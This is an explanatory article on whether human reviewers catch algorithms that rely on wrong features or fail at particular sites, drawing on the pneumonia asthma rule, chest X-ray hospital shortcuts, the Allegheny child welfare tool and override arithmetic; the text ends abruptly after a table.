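# Human Review as a Safeguard Against Algorithms That Use Wrong Features or Fail in Local Settings

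## What human review of an algorithm is meant to catch

In human review of an algorithm, a computer program makes a recommendation about a case and a person, the reviewer, decides whether to follow it. Child welfare agencies, hospitals, courts, benefits offices and insurers all use versions of this process. For example, a call screener sees a risk score beside a report of neglect, and a judge sees one beside a defendant's file. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* gives the usual reason for including a reviewer, which is that people bring expertise and an understanding of context that the machine may lack.

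Human reviewers are most needed to catch two faults, because ordinary accuracy testing tends to miss them. An algorithm may rely on a wrong feature, an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but is not a sound reason for the decision. It may also fail locally, with a high error rate at one site, in one group or in one situation, even though its average accuracy is good.

### From inputs to a decision

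A predictive algorithm starts from records of past cases with known outcomes. Each record lists features, such as age or blood pressure, and training finds the weights that best link those features to the outcome. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described a model of pneumonia deaths that is simple enough to show the arithmetic. It used 46 features of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. Each feature adds points to a baseline or subtracts them, and a formula turns the total into a probability:

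probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. For an 86-year-old with a fever above 41.5°C, age adds about 0.35 and the fever about 1. If nothing else about the patient changes the score, the total is −0.85 and the predicted risk is about 30 percent.

Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn that number into a recommendation. The software might, for example, recommend a hospital bed above 15 percent and treatment at home below it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because a different person may be responsible for each. The reviewer makes the decision, either by accepting the recommendation or by departing from it, which is an override. An override that replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision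 is a corrective override, and the case for human review depends on getting enough of those.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different jobs. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition that asks only for human input "at some level", and calls that definition practically meaningless. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase's history, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person's feedback trains the model.

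Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which is whether the output takes effect if the person does nothing. If it does not, the person is a gate, and from here on "human in the loop" refers only to this role. If it does, but the person could have stopped it, the person is a switch. Software that waits for approval and software that allows a short time for a veto may look alike on the screen, but when the reviewer is away, the first holds the output and the second lets it take effect. A third role is the auditor, who reviews logs or weekly totals afterwards. This is too late for the cases in the log, but the auditor can still change a cut-off or order retraining.

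| Role | If the person does nothing | Typical use | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each case (in the loop) | Nothing happens | Bail, diagnosis | Rubber-stamping under volume |
| Monitors and intervenes (on the loop) | The output takes effect | Fraud alerts, content moderation | Fading vigilance, too many alerts |
| Reviews aggregate results (over the loop) | The system carries on unchanged | Approval for use, periodic audit | Late discovery of individual harm |

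The uses and failures in the table come from Darapaneni and colleagues, who recommend layering the three roles according to the stakes. Another reason to combine them is that someone who approves cases one by one sees the patient or the family, which an auditor never does, and so might spot a bad reason for a recommendation. That reviewer doesn't see the error rates, which the auditor has.

According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be prepared for the job and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces risk. By that standard, a person who routinely approves everything is not providing oversight, even if the process requires their click.

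### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions used the pneumonia data to test whether machine learning could tell high-risk patients, who needed a hospital bed, from low-risk ones, who could safely stay at home. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

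The project was also testing a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana later recounted in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

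The pattern was real, but it was a bad reason to send patients home. Their risk was low because of the treatment they received, and sending them home would have taken that treatment away.

The team could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature, but chose not to use them because it could not read them to find out what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, the networks might have learned to predict lower risk for them. The team instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but had a visible weight for asthma that a person could change. When Caruana and colleagues later trained their newer readable model on the data, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that the last two patterns had the same cause as the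 asthma pattern but had not confirmed it.

In 2025, researchers built test cases of worsening patients with guidance from doctors. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) reports that models predicting death in hospital failed to recognise 66 percent of the injuries. Treatment effects need not be the cause of these failures. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) points out that the models were trained only on existing patient data. It also reports that about 65 percent of US hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models.

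### The model that recognised the hospital

The standard example of local failure comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They tested each model on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on images from elsewhere, including a hospital network in Indiana.

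| Training images from | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at NIH. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without from the pooled test images, roughly 73 times in 100 the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can rank those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

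Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right was a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Much of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore reflects an inflated home figure. In Indiana the pooled network ranked patients about as well as it did within Mount Sinai. Testing the single-hospital networks at each other's hospitals gives better evidence of real loss, because both drops were statistically significant. Their drops in Indiana were smaller and not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to support a firm conclusion.

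A further experiment isolated the effect of unequal pneumonia rates. The researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored higher on patients from those hospitals (0.899) but lower on patients in Indiana (0.641).

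### Why a good test score hides both faults

Developers normally set aside part of their data, train on the rest, and report accuracy on the part they set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not one that has learned a misleading pattern present throughout the data. The asthmatics in the test set had also been in intensive care, so a low predicted risk was correct for them. The test images carried the same tokens as the training images, so using the tokens to make predictions also improved accuracy on the test.

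Average accuracy can also hide failures at a small site. Suppose an algorithm handles 9,000 cases at a large hospital and 1,000 at a small clinic, and is right in 95 percent of the hospital's cases but only 60 percent of the clinic's. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent. If an update raises accuracy to 97 percent at the hospital but lowers it to 50 percent at the clinic, overall accuracy rises to 92.3 percent. Anyone choosing between the two versions by average accuracy will pick the update, even though it gets half the clinic's cases wrong.

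In benchmark tests, models that do better on data like their training data usually do better on new data too, which had reassured researchers. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, checked this with 1,800 chest X-ray models and 71,433 images from a hospital system that none of them had trained on. Across all the images, the models' accuracy on data like their training data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy at the new site. Within a subset of 55,000 images the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on data like their training data tended to do worse on the subset.

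The researchers found the subset with an algorithm that searches for such images, so it is a less natural group than "patients at the clinic". But they also tested the result on models not used in the search, and the patients who fared worse included recognisable groups, such as those with disease of the lining of the lungs. The size of the problem varies widely. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for anywhere from 6 to 75 percent of the new data.

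Testing at more sites, and reporting each one separately, is the obvious remedy for local failure. It helps less with wrong features, because a misleading pattern can hold everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would pass tests at any hospital that uses tubes, but miss the untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) suggests looking for a population in which the pattern should break. If the suspect clue is the patient's position, for example, someone would need to know of a ward that X-rays every patient in the same position.

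### What a person might notice, and might not

A reviewer often has information that was never made a feature, as when a doctor hears a patient struggling for breath or a caseworker has been inside the house. Some reviewers also understand cause and effect in their field. Doctors exposed the asthma rule because they knew that asthma was dangerous and what the hospital did about it. Other reviewers know the local setting. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with their colours inverted. The two departments had different pneumonia rates, and a network could perfectly separate their images. The researchers worked out what made the images separable only after going through some by hand, but a technician on the site could probably have told them in a minute.

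But reviewers may still miss these errors in daily use. The doctors in the 1990s could read the rule itself. If they had seen only one patient's predicted risk of, say, 6 percent, they could not have told from the number that asthma was involved. Local failure is even harder to notice when reviewing one case at a time, because a single case doesn't reveal an error rate, and the reviewer may never learn what happened to the patients who went home. Long use can also make reviewers less independent of the algorithm, which makes their review less valuable. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has used a warning system for so long that the clinician has adopted its criteria for identifying patients in danger.

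Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. The review also covers an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists read mammograms far less accurately after seeing a wrong suggestion. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor discharges a wheezing asthmatic because the software recommended it. An omission error is failing to act because the algorithm raised no flag. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of a novice nurse on a ward who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system had flagged nothing. Requiring staff to approve every alert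 would not help in this case, because the system raised no alert.

The opposite fault is ignoring an algorithm's good advice. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* calls this algorithm aversion and links it to tools that users find opaque or that leave them little autonomy. Repeated false alarms can have the same effect. After weeks of false sepsis alarms, the other nurse in *Deciding with the machine* dismisses each new one by reflex, which is understandable but dangerous when an alarm is correct.

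Measuring a reviewer's performance takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer correctly overrides, and the false override rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. On yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer who reverses every recommendation has a detection rate of 100 percent, but also a false override rate of 100 percent.

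## Checking that the reviewer knows something the algorithm does not

A reviewer who has the same inputs as the algorithm, and understands them no better, can correct it only by luck. So the first condition for useful review is that the reviewer has relevant knowledge that the algorithm lacks. This may be a fact about the case or, as with the asthma rule, the reason a pattern holds.

### The broken leg

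In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that a reviewer knows and an algorithm does not. If a formula based on a man's habits gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he broke his leg this morning, we should drop the prediction.

Building the exception into the formula would be hard. Few records of past cinema trips include a broken leg, so there is almost nothing to learn from, and countless other rare facts would also keep someone at home. A person doesn't need data on them, because anybody knows that someone with a broken leg is unlikely to go out.

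In 1989 Meehl returned to the example with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*. They accepted that a real broken leg justifies overriding the formula. But they objected that people who are free to override it find too many such exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

The cinema example makes overriding look easy because the fact is certain and almost completely determines the outcome. Most of what reviewers notice is less clear. A parent's hostile tone on the phone may seem as informative as a plaster cast, but it may be only weakly connected with danger to a child, and a reviewer who never learns how the cases turned out cannot discover this. The dispute is therefore about how often real exceptions occur and whether reviewers can tell them from false ones. A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers an unusual chance to study this.

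### The Allegheny glitch

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk-scoring tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its two models use county records on child welfare, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. One predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home, and the other whether somebody will report the child again. The software turns each probability into a score from 1, for the lowest-risk twentieth of cases, to 20, for the highest. The worker sees only the highest score that any child in the report receives from either model. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software also flags the case for investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

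Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some inputs, so many of the displayed scores were wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) note in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the workers did not know about the fault but could look up the correct values in the county's databases.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score that workers saw (the shown score) with the score that the models later produced from corrected inputs (the assessed score). In a 2022 paper also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova more fully analyzed 10,946 reports in which the worker had been free to decide. The shown score was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and correct in the rest, though many of the errors were small.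 Of the 2,849 cases that should have had a flag, 1,958 lacked one, and another 41 cases had a flag that they should not have had.

The researchers first checked whether the tool had changed workers' decisions, because workers who ignored it would also have avoided its errors. The tool did change their decisions. After the launch, workers investigated 77 percent of the cases with an assessed flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the others, down from 61 percent.

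Fogliato and colleagues then compared reports with similar assessed scores, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Workers investigated more of the cases whose shown scores were too low, whereas they would have investigated fewer if they had simply followed the screen. The odds of an investigation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 1.7 times those for correctly scored cases, equivalent, for example, to a rise from 50 percent to 63 percent. Those investigations were also more likely to end with the agency offering the family services or reopening an earlier case. These look like corrective overrides that prevented omission errors. The missing flags did little harm either, since workers investigated cases with an assessed flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

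The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high in the 41 cases with wrongly shown flags as in similar cases without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. This hints at commission errors, but 41 cases are too few to establish them, and neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier interpreted workers' responses to wrong flags more favourably. In a slightly different sample, they found that workers investigated 57 percent of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 percent of all flagged cases. If a flag counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the assessed score, workers detected 43 percent of the wrong flags. Both interpretations can be true, because workers may discount a wrong flag somewhat and still investigate more often than they would have without it. The comparison with unflagged cases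 is a better test of whether the flag misled workers.

### The racial gap with and without the workers

Fogliato and colleagues also worked out whom the county would have investigated if the algorithm had decided alone. They selected cases from the highest shown score down until they reached the county's actual total number of investigations.

| Who decides | Investigated, reports with a Black child | Investigated, other reports | Gap |
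|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Algorithm alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The pattern for poverty was similar. With the tool, workers investigated 58 percent of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 57 percent of the rest, while the algorithm alone would have investigated 65 and 54 percent.

Workers responded to the score similarly regardless of the child's race, so the researchers attribute the smaller gap to the other information workers used. (In some studies of bail, judges' uneven overrides widened racial gaps.) But the simulation used the faulty scores. Cheng and Chouldechova found that white children's scores were too high more often than Black children's, so correct scores would probably have produced an even wider gap for the algorithm alone. A narrower gap also doesn't show that workers chose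 the right families, because nobody knows how many children in each group were in danger.

### How far the Allegheny result carries

The glitch did not affect scores at random. A false zero changes the score only if the family has something on record, and Fogliato and colleagues could predict the size of the error moderately well from other features of the case. Cases with understated scores may therefore have been riskier than others with the same assessed score. Workers may have reacted to an obviously worrying report without suspecting that the score was wrong. That would serve the child just as well, but it is weaker evidence that people notice errors.

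The outcome data also don't show how many children came to harm after their cases were dismissed, because the agency learns what is happening in a home only if it investigates. And the agency itself decides whether a family receives services, a decision that may depend on the same records that influenced the call worker.

In the Allegheny study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the algorithm would have produced with the right inputs. A worker who opens the file and finds six earlier reports can make up for a query that returned zero. But if the query had worked and the algorithm gave earlier reports too much weight, the same worker would find nothing in the file to correct and might well share the mistake. The study is therefore good evidence that people can compensate for bad input data, but much weaker evidence that they can spot a wrong feature or a local failure, the two faults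 that review should catch.

Fogliato and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they suggested some reasons after talking to the county's staff. Workers had the call and the raw records, with time to inspect them. Many had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. The researchers were less sure how showing a number with no explanation affected the workers. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

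### Whether experience without the tool helped

Cheng and Chouldechova tested the part about experience, using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to the end of 2019. They divided the hotline's 76 workers into three groups. The 11 senior workers had each handled at least 300 reports before the launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior workers had started after the launch and each handled at least 300. The other 49 were temporary.

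Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers did. Senior workers were about 15 percentage points more likely to investigate a report scored 20 than an otherwise similar report scored 1, and junior workers were about 21 points more likely. Senior workers also investigated more often overall, by about six percentage points at a typical score of 13.

But the senior workers were no better at making up for the glitch. Among unflagged reports with the same displayed score, senior workers were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. The difference was 15 points for junior workers and 14 for temporary workers.

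This counts against the idea that years of deciding without a score protected the hotline, but doesn't rule it out. Supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, and the study measured how workers decided, not whether they decided well. It also doesn't show what happens after a decade, when nobody remembers working without the tool and skills may have faded. Access to the records is the more plausible explanation, since all three groups had it.

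### When the missing information is in every case

Cases like Meehl's broken leg are rare, but an algorithm can also lack important information in every case. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied such a tool in a large Colorado county. It scored children from 1 to 20 on their risk of removal from home, based mostly on their families' past contact with the agency. The tool did not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reached the state servers on which the model ran.

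The county's training gave workers two examples of what this meant. A child with no history would get a low score even if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history would get a high score even if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Like a broken leg, these exceptions are easy to recognise and plainly relevant. They are also common enough for the county to teach in advance.

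The researchers ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed every report, but could see the score for only some families. The researchers checked hospital records, which also covered the children whose reports the teams dismissed, and found that access to the score reduced injury admissions by 21 percent. That result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit just passes it.

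Teams with the score investigated no more families overall, and no more high-scoring families, than teams without it. They seem to have chosen better among families at the same level of risk, because the children they dismissed went on to have fewer of these hospital visits than the children dismissed by the other teams. They also used words such as "new" and "prior" more often in their notes, which suggests that having a summary of the family's history let them pay more attention to what had changed.

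This trial is the best evidence so far that people can combine a score with what only they know, and it measures harm to children directly. However, people reviewed every family in the trial, with or without the algorithm's help, so the trial could not measure how the algorithm would have performed alone. Grimon and Mills could only estimate that, and their estimates favour using people and the algorithm together.

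### How caseworkers explain a departure from the score

Reviewers who have extra information may not use it well. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. The county's tool was similar and used 460 inputs, none of them from the current report. Some teams had access to the score and looked at it after forming their own view.

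When the score agreed with them, they moved on. A score in the middle of the range made little impression, and one worker called such scores "useless". When the score disagreed, they usually explained why it was off, and their explanations fell into three groups:

- The tool relied too much on history. In one case a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother, and a worker guessed that without the family's earlier record the score would have been 1.
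- The tool gave too much weight to one factor. Workers put another high score down to alcohol, although the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- The tool lacked context. Teams dismissed four reports because the family was already working with a social worker or had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

Some of these explanations are better than others. Anyone can check whether the tool lacked a fact by looking at the list of inputs, and the injury was indeed missing from it. A claim about how much weight the tool gave to alcohol was a guess, because workers couldn't see the weights. Some workers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but criminal records were not an input. A worker who mentally lowers a score to correct for a criminal record it never included makes the score less accurate.

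Explaining a score by the family's history is also weak because that explanation is always available. A reviewer can attribute a high score to a long record and a low score to the lack of one. An explanation that fits every score can't help the reviewer find the wrong ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had this kind of explanation in mind.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of the score, which was 16 in one case and 20 in the other. In both, the team had meant to dismiss the report but then took it more seriously. The researchers did not follow up the children, so the recordings can't show whether the teams were right not to change their decisions in the other cases. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when few workers knew much about it.

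### Testing for extra knowledge in past cases

An organisation can test whether its experts know something the algorithm does not, rather than rely on what they say they know. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test for this that uses the algorithm's inputs, the expert's decision and the outcome from each past case.

Comparing the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's would not answer the question. Suppose the risk depends on two facts. The algorithm has only one of them but uses it precisely, while the expert has both and uses them crudely. The algorithm may well be more accurate, yet the expert still has information that it lacks. The test looks for that information directly:

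1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as nearly identical as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made about the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the expert really made, counting a tie as half.

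If the expert uses nothing beyond the inputs, it is a matter of chance which of two identical-looking cases gets which decision, so swapping should help as often as it hurts. If almost every shuffled version does worse than the expert did, chance is a poor explanation. In symbols, the hypothesis under test is

Y ⊥ D | X

which means that once we know the inputs X, the expert's decision D gives no further information about the outcome Y.

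Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, whom doctors had to either admit or send home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, adds up points for nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted admission as the correct decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and came back within 30 days.

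| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors had the lowest overall accuracy. The most accurate rule would be dangerous to adopt because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need a bed. But even the cautious rule was more accurate than the doctors, and it missed barely more of these patients than they did.

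The test nevertheless found that the doctors knew something extra. In the first 100 pairs, both patients had identical inputs. Most swaps made no difference, usually because the doctors had admitted both patients. Only six changed the number of errors, with five increasing it and one reducing it. If the doctors knew nothing extra, each of those six swaps would be equally likely to increase or reduce errors, like a coin toss. Of the 64 possible results, one gives fewer errors than the doctors made and six give a tie. Counting each tie as half gives (1 + 3)/64, or about 6 percent, which is weak evidence at best. With 500 pairs, 21 swaps increased the number of errors and two reduced it. Chance would do as well as the doctors less than once in 1,000 tries.

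The test cannot identify the extra information. One possibility is the use of blood-thinning medicine, which makes severe bleeding more likely but is not among the nine characteristics and may be missing from the patient's record. A low probability also doesn't mean that the information is very useful. Even among 1,000 pairs, only 44 swaps changed the number of errors. And even if the doctors' decisions contain useful information, the same doctors may not override a score wisely once they see it.

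This check is harder to carry out in other settings. With hundreds of inputs, as in Allegheny, few cases will match closely. An organisation can pair cases by the algorithm's prediction instead, but then a positive result may only mean that the experts make better use of an input the algorithm already has, a problem that retraining might fix. The organisation also needs outcomes for the cases the expert dismissed. The hospital could get them by tracking which patients came back, and a child welfare agency might use hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did. The expert's decision also must not change the outcome. If prompt treatment saves a patient who would otherwise have died, the admission may look needless in the record, much as successful treatment made asthma look harmless.

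### Questions to answer before launch

An organisation can answer most of the following before any reviewer sees a live score.

- What will reviewers know that is not among the algorithm's inputs? "Context" is too vague an answer. Staff should be able to name particular facts and describe cases in which those facts would change the decision.
- Could the algorithm have the information instead? If a hospital already records blood thinners reliably, adding them as an input may work better than hoping that every doctor remembers to ask.
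- Will the information reach the reviewer in time, and by a separate route? The Allegheny workers could open the original records. If their screens had drawn on the same faulty queries as the score, they would have seen the same false zeros.
- Can reviewers say correctly what the algorithm uses? A short quiz would have caught the mistake about criminal records in Douglas County.
- Does their knowledge fit the fault that worries the organisation? A radiologist who reads images remotely for five hospitals may know a great deal about lungs but little about how any one hospital takes its pictures.
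- Do past decisions contain the extra information? The pairing test can help here if there are enough cases. If only six swaps change anything, as in the first 100 pairs of emergency patients, the organisation should collect more before it draws a conclusion either way.

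## Working out whether overrides prevent more errors than they cause

Even a reviewer with useful knowledge will override some correct recommendations. Review reduces errors only if the overrides that fix errors outnumber the ones that introduce them, which depends partly on the algorithm's accuracy. When the algorithm is nearly always right, even a good reviewer has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones.

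### Counting errors with and without review

Three rates determine the result for a yes-or-no decision: the algorithm's error rate (e), the reviewer's detection rate (d) and the reviewer's false override rate (f). Some errors remain because the reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, which happens in a share e(1 − d) of all cases. Others arise because the reviewer reverses a right one, which happens in a share (1 − e)f. Together they give

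error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate is simply e, so review helps only if

d / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the ratio of correct to incorrect recommendations. For an algorithm that errs in 5 percent of cases, this ratio is 19, so the detection rate has to be more than 19 times the false override rate.

Suppose Ana and Ben both review this algorithm's recommendations and both catch half of its errors. Ana wrongly overrides 2 percent of the correct recommendations, and Ben 4 percent.

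| Per 1,000 cases | No review | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Total errors | 50 | 44 | 63 |

Ben overrides 4 percent of the correct recommendations. With a detection rate of 50 percent, the break-even false override rate is about 2.6 percent, so his employer would make fewer errors without him.

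The requirement gets stricter as the algorithm improves. If a new version errs in 1 percent of cases and Ana's rates stay the same, her review raises the number of errors per 1,000 cases from 10 to about 25. An upgrade can therefore make previously worthwhile review harmful, even if the reviewer performs as well as before.

### A failing site inside a good average

If the algorithm errs in 30 percent of cases at one site, it makes only 2.3 right recommendations there for every wrong one. Ben's detection rate is 12.5 times his false override rate, well above 2.3, so his overrides cut the site's errors from 300 per 1,000 cases to 178.

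If the site handles a tenth of all cases, this success almost disappears from the total.

| Per 1,000 cases overall | No review | Ben reviews everything |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the failing site (100 cases) | 30 | 17.8 |
| Errors elsewhere (900 cases) | 45 | 56.7 |
| Total errors | 75 | 74.5 |

Ben prevents about 12 errors at the failing site and adds about 12 elsewhere, so his effect doesn't show in the totals. If he reviewed only the failing site, the total would fall to 62.8, but his employer would first have to know which site was failing. The calculation assumes that Ben's rates are the same everywhere, but a local fault could be unusually easy or hard for him to notice.

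### Weighting errors by harm

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. In a hospital, keeping a healthy patient overnight is an error, and so is sending home someone who then dies. If H is the average harm of the errors that a reviewer corrects and h is the average harm of those the reviewer introduces, review reduces total harm when

e × d × H > (1 − e) × f × h

At the 5 percent error rate, Ben corrects 25 errors per 1,000 cases and introduces 38. His review is therefore worthwhile if the errors he corrects are, on average, more than about 1.5 times as harmful as the ones he introduces.

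The same reasoning can justify review as protection against rare disasters. Suppose the algorithm makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and 10 of those errors would be fatal. Ben catches 8 of the fatal errors and half of the others, but still reverses 4 percent of the correct recommendations.

| Per 10,000 cases | No review | Ben reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal errors | 10 | 2 |
| Ordinary errors | 490 | 625 |

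He prevents 8 deaths but adds 135 ordinary errors, or about 17 for each death prevented. If the ordinary errors are unnecessary nights in hospital, most people would accept that exchange.

But Ben also makes 380 false overrides, and if 8 of the patients he wrongly sends home die, he saves nobody on balance. The hospital could reduce this danger by letting him admit patients the algorithm would send home, but requiring a second opinion before he sends home a patient the algorithm would admit.

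### When the same cue misleads both

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the detection rate, which depends on the reviewer's accuracy in the cases the algorithm gets wrong. Suppose a caseworker judging alone is 90 percent accurate, erring in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the algorithm errs in 50. If their errors are unrelated, the caseworker will be wrong in about 5 of the algorithm's 50 error cases and could correct the other 45. But if both give too much weight to a long family record, a caseworker with the same overall accuracy might be wrong in 40 of those 50 cases and could correct only 10.

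Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, calculated how much such overlap costs. In their model, each judge, human or machine, receives a noisy signal in which the right answer stands out to some degree. For two equally good judges, combining the signals in the best possible way multiplies their strength by

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the noise in one signal and the noise in the other. With unrelated noise (ρ = 0) the combined signal is 41 percent stronger than either alone. The gain falls to 20 percent at a correlation of 0.4 and 8 percent at 0.7, and it vanishes at 1.

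The researchers estimated these correlations from 4,800 blurred or distorted images that both people and image-recognition networks had classified. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person could therefore improve a network's classifications more than a second network could. However, these gains are for judgments combined by a statistical model, whereas a reviewer has to combine them by intuition.

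Newer systems show a similar pattern. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a claim is true or an AI agent's plan is unsafe. A committee's answer was the most common answer among three people. The committees' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with language models' errors, while the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60 with each other.

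Some committees worked unaided, while others saw three possible answers from Sonnet or worked through subtasks that Gemini had mostly filled in. We can calculate from the published figures what would happen if the committee's answer always replaced the model's.

| Committee | Detection rate | False override rate | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy from model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
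| Unaided, replacing Sonnet | 37% | 24% | 1.5 | 1.9 | −2.8 points |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 21% | 16% | 1.3 | 1.9 | −3.6 points |
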